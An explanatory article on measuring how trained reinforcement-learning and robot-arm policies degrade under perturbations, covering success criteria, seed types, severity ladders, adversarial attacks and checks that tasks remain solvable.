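# Perturbation sweeps of trained reinforcement-learning policies: measuring where success breaks down and how training seeds change the answer

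## What a perturbation sweep measures

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, adjusting it to collect more of a numerical reward. A controller that does well in the simulator may still fail where the sensors are noisier, the floor is more slippery or the motors respond late. A perturbation sweep measures how much disturbance a trained controller can tolerate. The tester freezes the controller, makes one disturbance stronger step by step, and records how often the controller succeeds at each strength.

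Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, ran a small sweep of this kind on a simulated humanoid robot. The controller had to keep the robot standing for 20 seconds while it was pushed in a random direction for one second every five seconds. With their baseline controller, the robot stayed up in all 20 trials at 30 newtons, in 9 of 20 at 40 newtons, and in none at 50 newtons. Only 20 trials per force are enough to show a sharp drop here, because exact 95% intervals put the true success rate above 83% at 30 newtons and below 17% at 50. The robot therefore goes from nearly always standing to nearly always falling within 20 newtons, but the sweep tested too few forces to show where in that range the drop is steepest.

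### The basic terms

The *policy* is the trained controller, which maps what an agent observes to what it does. Each 20-second trial is an *episode*, one attempt at the task from a starting state to success, failure or time-out. The *success criterion* is not falling, and the *success rate* is the share of episodes that meet it. The *nominal condition* is the unperturbed task, here walking with no pushes. A *perturbation family* is one kind of disturbance with an adjustable strength, called its *magnitude*. Here the family is pushes, and the magnitude is their force in newtons. The *degradation curve* plots success rate against magnitude, and its steep part is the *cliff*. The *failure point* is a single magnitude that summarizes the cliff, chosen by a rule such as where the curve crosses 50%.

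A perturbation's nominal value can be nonzero. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trains policies on the nominal task and applies perturbations only at evaluation. Its action perturbation has a nominal value of 0, but its pole-length perturbation is a multiplier with a nominal value of 1. A sweep over pole length can therefore go below or above the nominal value, and success may drop sharply in both directions.

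The success criterion deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the same episodes can produce quite different curves under different criteria. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for robots, counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. Under this criterion, an episode still counts as a success if a disturbance makes the robot drop an object it has already lifted.

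*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that must complete a task without exceeding a safety budget. Without observation noise, one simulated car failed the task in 0% of episodes and violated the safety budget in 20%. At two increasing noise levels, task failures rose to 70% and then 81%, while safety violations fell to 15% and then 14%, presumably because a car that gets nowhere meets fewer hazards. Someone who measured only safety would conclude that noise improves this policy. *CORE-RL* avoids this mistake by counting an episode as a failure if the policy either fails the task or exceeds the safety budget.

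### What the success rate averages over

Write $\pi_s$ for the policy that a given training procedure produces from training seed $s$, the random number that fixes the policy's initial weights, its exploration and the order of its data. The success rate of that policy at magnitude $m$ is

$$p_s(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\omega,\,\delta \sim D_m}\big[\,Y(\pi_s, x, \omega, \delta)\,\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average runs over the starting state $x$, the chance events $\omega$ within the episode (including the policy's own dice, if it samples its actions), and the random draw $\delta$ of the perturbation from its distribution $D_m$ at that magnitude. The policy and the magnitude stay fixed. Nobody observes $p_s(m)$ itself; a tester runs $n$ episodes, counts $k$ successes and estimates it by $k/n$.

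For the humanoid, $\delta$ includes the direction of each push. The 45% at 40 newtons is an average over directions, so it could mean that the robot has a roughly even chance of staying up whatever the direction, or that it withstands pushes from the front and always falls when pushed from the side.

The success rate also depends on episode length. If a trial has four pushes and their outcomes are independent, a 45% success rate means the robot survives about 82% of single pushes. A longer trial with more pushes would give a lower curve for the same robot.

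What a sweep measures also depends on how often the perturbation changes, even when its family and magnitude stay the same. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself, allows a new disturbance at every step or only once per episode. Sensor noise redrawn at every step gives each episode a similar mix of favorable and unfavorable noise, while a robot mass drawn once per episode makes some episodes easy and others hard.

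### Three different things called a seed

Retraining with a different *training seed* produces a new policy. An *evaluation seed* fixes the starting state and chance events of a test episode. A *perturbation seed* fixes the disturbance, such as the exact sequence of noise values. Papers call all three "seeds", but changing each one tests something different.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) reports both the average success rate and the variation between training runs on an unperturbed grid-world task, in which an agent with a narrow field of view must find and pick up a red ball. Across 30 training seeds, a network with memory had an average success rate of 84%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points between policies. The standard deviation measures how much the success rate depends on the training run.

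Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the same frozen weights on the same maps, changing only the random numbers that pick the agent's actions. Two such replays of the 30 policies correlated at 0.81. Because the policies were unchanged, this correlation measures how repeatable the test is. Rerunning a policy on the same 64 maps doesn't measure its success on other maps, because each map fixes where everything starts.

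GS and colleagues perturbed a car's physical parameters in two ways. In one test, they scaled its mass and friction by fixed factors such as 0.75 or 1.25, which measures whether the policy copes with that particular changed car. In another, they drew the parameters afresh for every episode from a range, and widened the range to increase the perturbation's magnitude. This measures how often the policy copes when cars vary by that much. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for testing robust reinforcement learning, gives each perturbation its own seed, so a tester can replay the same disturbance against another policy.

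The naming in published work is a mess, and a reader has to check what "three seeds" means each time:

- *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies trained without reinforcement learning, reports three seed groups and 1,500 test episodes per model and visual condition on one benchmark. All of them come from a single training run.
- In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a tool for sweeps with adversarial attacks, the option `--seeds 0 1 2` generates seeds for test episodes. It does not train three policies.
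- *TANDEM* (2026) has "training seeds", but they pick the simulated worlds in which the agents practise. A separate number, 42 for every method, fixes the initial weights.
- In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) one number controls the initial weights, the training batches and the test environment together, so the spread across its five seeds mixes training luck with testing luck.

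Using a single seed for both the agent and the environment also causes trouble in comparisons. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two network designs that both run with a global seed of 0. The larger network draws more random numbers to initialize its weights, so the environment starts in a different state and the two agents see very different data. Separate seeds for the agent and the environment prevent this.

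### One policy, or the recipe behind it

How robust a single policy is depends on $p_s(m)$ for its seed $s$, which more test episodes help to estimate. How robust the policies from a *training recipe* are depends on how $p_s(m)$ varies with $s$, so measuring it requires more training runs. The recipe is everything the policies share apart from the seed: the algorithm, the environment or data, the budget and the settings.

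GS and colleagues imagine a customer who must accept or reject a finished policy from a vendor, so they train one policy per algorithm and task, always with seed 0, and run each for 10,000 episodes per condition. This estimates every success rate to within about one percentage point. The design is right for a customer who will deploy only those weights, but it doesn't show how a policy trained with seed 1 would perform. Any ranking based on it therefore compares four trained policies rather than the algorithms themselves. *TANDEM* uses the same design, with one policy per method and 100 held-out worlds, and states that its comparisons hold only for the shared random draw.

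For the second question, *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) is a good model. The task is a pendulum whose motor command flips direction with some probability, which serves as the perturbation magnitude. The study tunes its settings on five seeds, then trains policies from ten other seeds, runs each policy for 100 episodes and averages the results into one number per policy. It computes confidence intervals from those ten averages rather than from the 1,000 individual episodes.

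In Reveron-Fonseca's figures for a smaller network without memory, the training seed explains only about 1% of the variance in whether a single episode succeeds. The map and luck explain most of it. But map difficulty is common to all the policies, and luck averages out over 64 maps, while the training seed's effect on the policy is present in every episode. So real differences between policies make up 63% of the seed-to-seed variance in the final scores.

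With few episodes, it can be impossible to distinguish differences between training seeds from variation between tests of the same policy. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm policies trained by imitating human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations, one training seed of a method called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 and the second scored 7. The policy that scored 7 scored only 2 when it was re-tested six days later.

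### Why return can draw a different curve

Many papers plot *return*, the total reward in an episode, whereas the sweeps described here plot success rate. A disturbance can lower either one more than the other. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, a success at step $t$ earns $1 - 0.9t/32$, so an agent that picks up the ball at step 8 earns 0.775. A disturbance that delayed the pickup to step 24 would reduce the return to 0.325, less than half, without changing the success rate.

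A policy can earn a high return and still have a success rate of zero. The pole-balancing task in *CALF* (2026), a study of control over unreliable networks, gives one point per step for up to 500 steps. If success means lasting all 500, a policy that always drops the pole at step 490 earns 98% of the maximum return but never succeeds. *CALF* records both return and success rate, which requires no extra runs.

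Reward can also omit something the success criterion includes. On a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that two methods had the same performance score, 99.6%, but one stayed within its joint-strain budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Return came first historically. In 2017 Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained 50 policies per task from different seeds and plotted average reward against changed mass and friction. A year later Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, swept observation noise, again measuring return, and found a cliff in a pendulum task played from pixels: agents with nominal returns anywhere from −128 to −84 were unharmed at a noise variance of 0.001 and had all collapsed to about −200 at 0.002. (Their "training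 seeds" are starting states, not separately trained policies.)

### Why nominal performance does not fix the curve

The nominal success rate is one point on the curve and is often uninformative. A robot that sways slightly and one that stumbles and barely recovers both count as successes, so a rate near 100% doesn't show how much margin is left. Leng and colleagues compared a baseline with a second network, which they tested at three settings of the trade-off between following commands and yielding to pushes. At 30 newtons, all three settings matched the baseline's 100% success rate. At 50 newtons, their success rates were 35%, 50% and 50%, while the baseline's was zero.

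Curves can also cross. The table shows GS and colleagues' results for four policies on a navigation task with Gaussian noise of intensity 0.10. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and "Lag" marks versions that penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

| Policy | Success, nominal | Success, action noise | Mean reward, action noise | Success, action and observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
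| PPO | 89% | 90% | 26.3 | 52% |
| PPO-Lag | 92% | 92% | 11.1 | 21% |
| TRPO | 88% | 88% | 27.0 | 62% |
| TRPO-Lag | 97% | 97% | 21.6 | 32% |

Under action noise alone, TRPO has the highest reward and the lowest success rate. When the observations are noisy too, the policy that was worst in the nominal condition becomes the best of the four, and both safety-trained policies drop below both ordinary ones. TRPO-Lag, with its 97%, is therefore a good choice for a robot with imprecise motors but a bad one if the sensors are also noisy. With one training seed per algorithm, these figures cannot show whether safety training causes the reversal. Policies that differ only in their training seed can also perform differently under a disturbance, since it can push them into states that nominal training rarely visited.

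## Choosing perturbations and severity levels

In GS and colleagues' navigation task, adding observation noise on top of action noise moved TRPO from last place to first. Reporting only that a policy "tolerates noise" therefore tells readers little, because the result depends on where the noise entered, how large it was and in what units, how often it changed, and which magnitudes the tester tried.

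### Where a disturbance can enter

Chen and colleagues sort disturbances by where they enter the loop between policy and environment. Five of these entry points matter for a sweep.

| Entry point | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The information the policy receives | Sensor noise, a constant sensor offset |
| Actions | The command, on its way to the motors | Motor noise, a command turned by some angle |
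| Dynamics | How the world responds to a command | Friction, gravity, mass, wind, pushes |
| Timing | When readings arrive and commands take effect | Delayed sensing, delayed action, irregular control periods |
| Scene meaning | The look or layout of things the task refers to | Image blur, changed colors, a displaced goal |

The same sensor fault can enter at two of these points, with very different results. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that had learned to control a simulated robot arm from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The tests added random errors of about 2 cm to the arm's estimate of its hand position. A policy called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of 100 episodes when only the policy received the faulty estimate, but in 47% when the low-level controller that drives the joints received it instead. The policy can see the arm through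 its cameras, so a wrong position estimate does little harm there, but a controller given the same estimate moves the arm to the wrong place. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would affect both, so a sweep that corrupts only the policy's input understates the damage.

Chen and colleagues also list the reward as an entry point, but a sweep can leave it out. A frozen policy computes its action from its observation, and its weights no longer change in response to the reward, so corrupting the reward changes the recorded score but not the behavior. Chen and colleagues accordingly apply reward disturbances only during training and then evaluate the policies under nominal conditions. The exception is an agent that receives its past rewards as an input, since a corrupted reward is then an observation perturbation.

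Disturbances to the policy itself are a borderline case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, add noise to the internal activations of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, remove parts of their networks, or store their weights at lower precision. Removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly wiped out performance on a web-shopping task. A tester can plot success against the share of channels removed, but each point on that curve comes from a different policy.

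### Specifying a perturbation exactly

Chen and colleagues define a perturbation by seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, an optional schedule, and seed. The source is where the disturbance enters, and the factor is the quantity disturbed, such as friction. The mode is how the disturbance is generated, for example at random or by an attack. The resampling rule sets how often a new value replaces the old one, and the schedule sets how the strength changes during an episode.

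For a balancing robot, a full specification might read: observation, tilt angle, random, uniform within ±0.30 radians, redrawn every step, no schedule, seed 7. Changing "redrawn every step" to "held for the episode" can move the cliff. Suppose the robot can cope with any constant tilt error up to 0.15 radians and falls over with a larger one. If the tester draws one error between $-m$ and $m$ per episode and holds it, the robot stays up whenever the draw lands within ±0.15, so for $m \ge 0.15$

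$$p(m) = \frac{0.15}{m}.$$

The success rate is 100% at $m = 0.15$, 50% at 0.30 and 25% at 0.60.

With a new draw at every step and $m = 0.30$, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.17 radians, but the standard deviation of their average over 25 steps is only 0.035 radians. A robot that responds slowly in effect averages the readings and may never fall, while one that reacts sharply to each reading may shake itself over at a much smaller $m$. The curve for one way of drawing the errors can't be worked out from the curve for the other, and "sensor noise of 0.30" in a paper could refer to either.

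The timing of a perturbation also affects how much harm it does. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained robot-arm policies in scenes that change partway through a task. For three of the policies, it also compared a camera shift present from the start with the same shift introduced once the gripper approached its target. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 cases with the original camera, in 12.4% when the camera moved partway through, and in 1.3% when it had moved before the start. The other two policies also succeeded more often with the late shift than the early one, by about four percentage points. With the late shift, a policy can use the familiar view to get close to its target.

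The seven fields don't show whether a perturbation to the motor commands is applied before or after clipping. Software usually clips commands to the motors' limits. If a command is already at its upper limit of 1.0, adding 0.1 before clipping has no effect, while adding 0.1 after clipping exceeds the limit. A policy that often drives its motors at full power could therefore look robust to noise that clipping removes. Chen and colleagues add their action noise after clipping but apply one of their attacks before it, and they record the order for each.

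### Fixed, random and adversarial perturbations

A curve over fixed changes, such as GS and colleagues' scaled car masses, shows the success rate at each change, while a curve over random draws shows an average that may include many harmless changes. The same policy can therefore have different failure points in the two modes. With a fixed tilt error, the balancing robot's success rate drops from 100% to zero at 0.15 radians. With an error drawn between $-m$ and $m$ and then held constant, the success rate declines gradually and crosses 50% at $m = 0.30$. The failure point doubles even though the robot tolerates the same errors in both sweeps. Failure points from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same mode.

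An adversarial perturbation comes from a search for the disturbance, within a size limit, that does the most harm. Write $p(\pi, \delta)$ for the success rate of policy $\pi$ under a disturbance strategy $\delta$, and $p_A(m)$ for the success rate under the strategy that attack $A$ finds within the limit $m$. Then

$$p_A(m) \;\ge\; \inf_{\|\delta\| \le m} p(\pi, \delta).$$

The right-hand side is the true worst case. The attack finds only one of the permitted disturbances, which may not be the worst, so its curve is an upper bound on worst-case success. Success may start to drop sharply at a smaller magnitude than the curve shows, and a weak search makes a policy look more robust than it is.

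The measured curve provides a partial check on the search. The true worst-case curve can never rise with $m$, because a larger limit still permits every smaller disturbance. If the measured curve rises by more than sampling error, the attack missed a more damaging disturbance at the larger limit. A falling curve doesn't show that the search found the worst case, since a poor attack also does more damage when the limit is larger.

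Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, ran random and adversarial sweeps on the same policy. One network trained with PPO controlled four agents that had to reach their goals on a small grid. Each agent saw a 5×5 window of its surroundings, encoded as zeros and ones, and the perturbations altered these numbers. Of the 21 settings tested, eleven used random noise or missing data, five used an attack that takes a single step along the network's gradient, and five used an attack that takes ten smaller steps. The success rate, measured as the share of agents that reached their goals, was 95.8% without perturbation, 73.3% on average over the 21 settings, and 2.5% in the worst one.

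Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to the single-step attack with a limit of 0.20 per number. The ten-step attack should normally be stronger, but with the same limit it still left 72.5% of agents reaching their goals, even after Ahmed took the worst result from five random starting points. Someone who ran only the ten-step attack would have concluded that this policy was fairly robust at 0.20. One possible reason is that both attacks try to change each agent's next action, so a different action counts as a successful attack even if it doesn't make the team fail. Ahmed doesn't claim to have found the true worst case, and the gap between the two attacks shows that a single search can miss it by a wide margin.

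Some policies also appear robust only because the attack doesn't work on them. The observation attack in Chen and colleagues' library requires a differentiable network without memory. A tester who wants an adversarial curve for a policy with memory needs a different attack, and shouldn't assume that both attacks search equally well when comparing their curves.

### Building a ladder of levels

A ladder is the list of magnitudes that a sweep tests. It should start where the disturbance does no visible harm, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the sharp drop in success begins at the first level or well below it. It should end where the policy mostly fails, with several levels in between. Leng and colleagues' push test had only one level in the range where success dropped sharply.

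In a well-documented example, Cui and colleagues kept the tasks, objects and starting states fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, along 11 axes with five levels each. The tasks come from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites of ten. Each model ran 500 episodes for each combination of suite, axis and level. The last column of the table gives the success rate at level 3 for the eight models that ran on all four suites. Their success rate without perturbation was 93.2%.

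| Axis | Levels 1 to 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera orientation | 2, 5, 10, 15, 25° | 59.6% |
| Camera position | 5, 10, 20, 35, 50° around the workspace, also nearer or farther | 44.8% |
| Camera field of view | ±2, 5, 8, 12, 18° | 77.7% |
| Wrist-camera mount | 1, 2, 4, 8, 15°, with a slide of 2 to 30 mm | 89.0% |
| Direction of commanded motion | 2, 5, 10, 15, 25° | 75.2% |
| Strength of commanded motion | ±5, 10, 20, 30, 50% | 90.8% |
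| Control rate (trained at 20 Hz) | 25, 10, 50, 5, 100 Hz | 78.6% |
| Noise in reported hand pose | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 mm, with 0.5 to 8° | 93.1% |
| Position of robot base | 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 cm, with 2 to 25° | 69.2% |
| Table height (two suites only) | ±1, 2, 4, 7, 10 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of gripper pads | ±5, 10, 15, 20, 25% | 84.6% |

Before the main runs, Cui and colleagues saved the perturbation for every episode in checksummed files. They therefore tested every model with the same perturbations from the same starting states, and nobody could adjust a level after seeing which model it favored. An experimenter who doesn't know where success drops sharply can run a coarse pilot, use it to choose the levels, and fix them before the main runs.

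The severity levels worked well on average, but they can miss the point where a particular policy breaks down. Averaged over all axes and the eight models, success fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at level 1, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels 2 to 5. On one suite, X-VLA fell from 97.8% to 37.6% at the first camera-position level, so most of its drop happens below 5 degrees, where the sweep has no data. Under errors in the strength of commanded motion, it averaged 96.8% over the five levels, barely below its nominal 97.6%, and the sweep ended before any sharp drop appeared. Testing X-VLA therefore calls for extra levels, smaller ones for camera position and larger ones for motion strength.

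Hardware measurements help to decide which severity levels matter in practice. For a two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues found from its logs that commands arrived 83 milliseconds late and carried noise of 0.020 radians. Both values correspond to the second of their four levels, so the sweep covers conditions milder and harsher than the real ones. It also helps to mark the range of conditions used in training. Their walking humanoid trained with action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, so success at 40 would only show that it could handle delays it had practised. They also tested it at 80 milliseconds, which is outside the training range.

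#### Order the levels by dose, one direction at a time

When a quantity can be either too large or too small, as pole length can, putting both directions on one severity scale makes the degradation curve hard to interpret. For the motor strength of a reaching arm, Chen and colleagues use levels of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2 times the nominal value, ordered by arithmetic distance from 1. This ranks a doubling as a larger change than a tenfold weakening. If weak motors cause the failures, success will drop over the first three levels and rise again at the fourth. Plotting success against the multiplier itself, on a logarithmic axis, avoids this problem. Another of their ladders consists of different kinds of attack on the action, which, they note, have no common distance from nominal. Its results belong in a bar chart rather than a degradation curve.

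Averaging the two directions also hides sharp drops in success that occur in only one of them. Cui and colleagues gave each episode a gripper with either worn or oversized pads. Replayed human demonstrations succeeded at 89% to 100% of their usual rate at every level of wear, but at only 37% to 72% with the most oversized pads, depending on the suite. A curve that pools both directions would make the replays look moderately sensitive to any change in pad size.

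#### Keep physical units

A level number such as "severity 3" has meaning only within the scale that defines it. Delays counted in control steps are hardly easier to compare, because step length varies between robots. A three-step delay lasts 24 milliseconds for Chen and colleagues' simulated hopping robot, 60 milliseconds for their humanoid and 150 milliseconds for the robot arm that Cui and colleagues used.

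Two perturbation families aren't necessarily comparable even when their severity is measured in the same unit. Chen and colleagues measured how much each disturbance altered the camera images of a policy trained on demonstrations. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of nominal, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely affected performance. A policy's 50% crossing for blur therefore can't be compared with its crossing for brightness, even after rescaling the axes.

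#### One setting is a thin sample

Some tests use just one or two settings per disturbance, and the choice of setting can then affect success more than the disturbance itself. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their eight mid-task events two fixed settings, such as two different camera shifts. Each policy's largest difference in success between an event's two settings was between 12.2 and 36.4 percentage points. For the policy π0.5, success differed by 35.6 points between the two camera shifts, while the camera event reduced its success by 23.9 points on average.

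The parameters may not explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues used different task cases for the two settings, and one set could have been harder. Running both settings from the same starting states would separate the two explanations.

### When the levels are out of order

The control-rate levels in the table are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 Hz, ordered by their ratio to the trained rate of 20 Hz: 1.25 times faster, 2 times slower, 2.5 times faster, 4 times slower and 5 times faster. Slowing the controller down is far more harmful than speeding it up, so success doesn't fall steadily from one level to the next, as Cui and colleagues' results for OpenVLA-OFT show. They therefore tell readers to go by the rate and ignore the level number.

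| Control rate | Level number | Success relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 4 | 10% |
| 10 Hz | 2 | 74% |
| 25 Hz | 1 | 100% |
| 50 Hz | 3 | 89% |
| 100 Hz | 5 | 71% |

Success falls, rises, falls and rises again when plotted against level number, but when plotted against rate it peaks near the trained 20 Hz and declines on both sides, dropping steeply between 10 and 5 Hz. Cui and colleagues had written down beforehand that this axis would have only a mild effect, and they left the wrong prediction in the record.

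Lowering the control rate is so harmful because it makes the arm overshoot. At the normal 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement in one control period, and the policy has learned to compensate by commanding large movements. At 5 Hz, each period is four times as long, and the arm completes about 64%. In one replayed sequence of eight commands, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm at 5 Hz.

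Control rate also shows how changing one setting can change several others. OpenVLA-OFT takes in new images, plans eight commands and executes them all before taking in more. At 5 Hz it therefore acts for 1.6 seconds without new images, compared with 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz. When Cui and colleagues gave it new images every 0.4 seconds, its success at 5 Hz rose from 10% to 80% of nominal. Giving it four times as long to finish the task raised success only to 21%. So most of the drop at 5 Hz comes from acting too long without new images, and reporting it as "sensitivity to control rate" would mislead an engineer about the cause.

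A time limit set in steps can cause a sharp drop in success when the step rate changes. An episode of 220 steps lasts 11 seconds at 20 Hz but only 2.2 seconds at 100 Hz. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled the number of steps so that every episode had the same duration. When they kept the number fixed as an experiment, OpenVLA-OFT's relative success at 100 Hz fell from 71% to 3%, almost entirely because of the step limit in the test script.

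### Checking that the task can still be done

Zero success is evidence against a policy only if another controller could have succeeded under the same conditions. A strong enough push will topple any robot, and no policy can find an object that none of its sensors detect. Cui and colleagues used several checks to test whether success was possible. Some of these checks failed, but they are as instructive as the ones that worked.

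The simplest way to check that a task can still be done under a perturbation is to replay a known solution with a correction for the fault. If the perturbation turns every commanded motion by 25 degrees, the tester takes a successful human demonstration and turns each command by 25 degrees the other way, so that the two rotations cancel. These corrected replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of their usual rate, so a controller that knew about the fault could still do the task. (Values above 100% are due to chance, as each rate is based on 20 replays.) The same check works for commands that come out too strong or too weak, unless the correction would exceed the motor limits.

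To check that the task was still solvable when the control rate changed, Cui and colleagues first replayed the demonstrations' commands with adjusted timing. The replays failed even under mild conditions because they were *open loop*, meaning that they issued a fixed list of commands without reading the arm's position and so could not correct errors. Their failure therefore did not show that the task was unsolvable. Cui and colleagues replaced them with a *closed-loop* controller, which follows the demonstration's path but reads the arm's true position at every step and steers back toward the path.

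Cui and colleagues counted a condition as solvable if the better controller reached 80% of its unperturbed success rate. It failed 6 of the 20 control-rate conditions and many of the cases with a moved base or table, which left 30 cases in doubt. In 29 of these, at least one of the tested policies reached 30% or more of its own nominal success rate, and the remaining case had 20 successes across four policies. The checking controller therefore proves that a task is possible when it succeeds, but it may fail only because it is a poor controller.

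Cui and colleagues found that dropping every condition that failed the check inflated the policies' scores, most of all for the less robust ones, because the rejected conditions tended to be the hard ones. On the table-height axis, dropping them also swapped the order of two policies. The researchers kept all conditions in the score and published the checks alongside it.

Camera perturbations need a different check because moving a camera doesn't change the physics but can push the target out of view. Cui and colleagues replayed a demonstration under each moved camera and checked in each frame whether every object relevant to the goal covered at least 15 pixels. In 5% of the camera episodes, at least one of these objects was almost never visible. With the camera at its fourth position level, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of episodes on one suite, but no goal object was out of sight in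 any of them, so hidden objects don't explain those failures.

Zhang and colleagues checked their changed scenes automatically for stable support, visibility and collisions, but they had not finished a human audit of whether the tasks remained feasible. Some of the losses they report could therefore come from tasks that no policy could complete.

A solvable perturbation may still be the wrong one to include. In Cui and colleagues' pilot, a delay of 400 milliseconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%, the largest drop of any fault, and a corrected replay solved every delay condition. They left delay out of the benchmark because software around the policy can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to stop before requesting the next command. That is reasonable for an arm on a table, where nothing else moves during the wait. A walking robot can't stop and wait mid-stride, so a sweep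 of a walking policy should include delay.

### Checking that the disturbance reaches the policy

A flat curve can mean that the policy is robust or that the disturbance never reached it. Two of the models that Cui and colleagues tested, NORA and MolmoAct, had exactly the same success rate with the strongest noise in the reported hand pose as with none, because their code never passes the reported pose to the network.

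To find out whether the other models used the pose, Cui and colleagues compared each model's first action with and without pose noise. The camera images are identical at the first step, so any difference must come from the corrupted pose. For π0.5, the action changed no more than it does between two ordinary runs, and the success rate hardly moved. For X-VLA, the action changed more than 20 times as much, and the success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7%. X-VLA commands absolute hand positions, so it needs the hand's current position. The test takes only one step per episode and, combined with a check of which inputs the network takes, distinguishes a policy that ignores an input from one that never receives it.

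The same faults can go unnoticed in a sweep of a reinforcement-learning policy. Preprocessing may clip the noise away, or the simulator may reset a changed friction value at the start of each episode. Cui and colleagues prevented one such error by making their software stop whenever a task did not support a change in table height. Otherwise the software would have run the normal task and recorded the result as a success under perturbation.

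Models that don't receive the perturbed input are useful as controls, because any change in their results must come from the test itself. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, but when Cui and colleagues moved that camera, 30 of 2,000 episodes ended differently from the unperturbed run, for a net gain of four successes. They could not find the cause. Another model, which doesn't use the hand pose, scored 2.2 percentage points higher with the strongest pose noise than without it, so Cui and colleagues do not interpret differences of that size anywhere in their results.

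## Running frozen policies on held-out evaluation seeds

Once the levels are fixed and the disturbance is known to reach the policy, the tester can run the sweep. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the rule that picks one checkpoint from each training run.
2. Freeze the policy's weights and everything that processes its inputs.
3. Set aside evaluation seeds that nothing has used before.
4. Write down the success criterion and the time limit.
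5. Run every policy at every level on those seeds.
6. Save the outcome of every episode.

Steps 1 to 4 come before any test episode because a tester who makes these choices after seeing results can raise the score without meaning to.

### Choices to make before testing

A training run saves copies of the policy as it goes, called checkpoints, and their success rates often go up and down. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and the tester runs 100 episodes on each and reports the best score. That score will average about 77%, with the extra seven points due to luck. Picking the best checkpoint separately at each perturbation level is even worse, because the resulting curve doesn't describe any single policy.

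The simplest way to choose a checkpoint is to take the last one. Chen and colleagues do this for every method in their main comparison except RFQI, which uses the best-checkpoint rule from its original code. A difference between RFQI and another method could therefore come from the training method or the selection rule. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on demonstrations, selects the checkpoint that best predicts the actions in a validation set, without using any test episodes. A reinforcement-learning policy usually has no demonstrations to predict, so the equivalent is to select its checkpoint on a separate set of validation episodes.

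Validation scores are noisy too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, trained robot-arm policies in rounds and kept a new policy only if it did at least as well as its predecessor on 200 validation episodes. In one run they accepted a candidate that scored 68.0% against its predecessor's 62.5%, but the run's final policy did 4.8 points worse on the official test than the policy from a comparison run. The candidate's 5.5-point lead is only a little more than one standard error, unless pairing (explained below) reduces the error.

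Many reinforcement-learning programs normalize each observation with a running mean and standard deviation, which the tester has to freeze along with the policy's weights. Suppose the running mean covers a million training steps, and the tester then runs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps with a constant sensor offset. If the mean keeps updating, it moves by 9% of the offset, so the program subtracts part of the error that the sweep is supposed to test. The results then also depend on the order in which the tester ran the perturbation levels.

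Other input settings can matter far more. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, trained policies with memory on demonstrations whose camera images arrived every 0.1 seconds, then tested the frozen policies at other rates. One task was to hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. With images every 0.2 seconds, one design succeeded in 94.7% of episodes when the software gave it the true interval, and in 0.7% when the software still gave it 0.1 seconds. The weights were the same in both tests. A policy with memory also needs its memory reset at the start of each episode, or one episode will affect the next. The tester should also say whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. Wang and colleagues sample during training and take the most likely action in tests.

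The success criterion needs more detail than people expect. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, pause with the cup above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. In a simulator, code applies the criterion, but someone still has to choose the thresholds. For the button task, Liang and colleagues require a single press of 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, then a retreat to above 0.30 meters, all within 12 seconds.

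The tester must also decide in advance which episodes count. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang and colleagues change the scene partway through a task, and they still count an episode if the policy never gets far enough to trigger the change. Dropping those episodes would remove many of a weak policy's failures.

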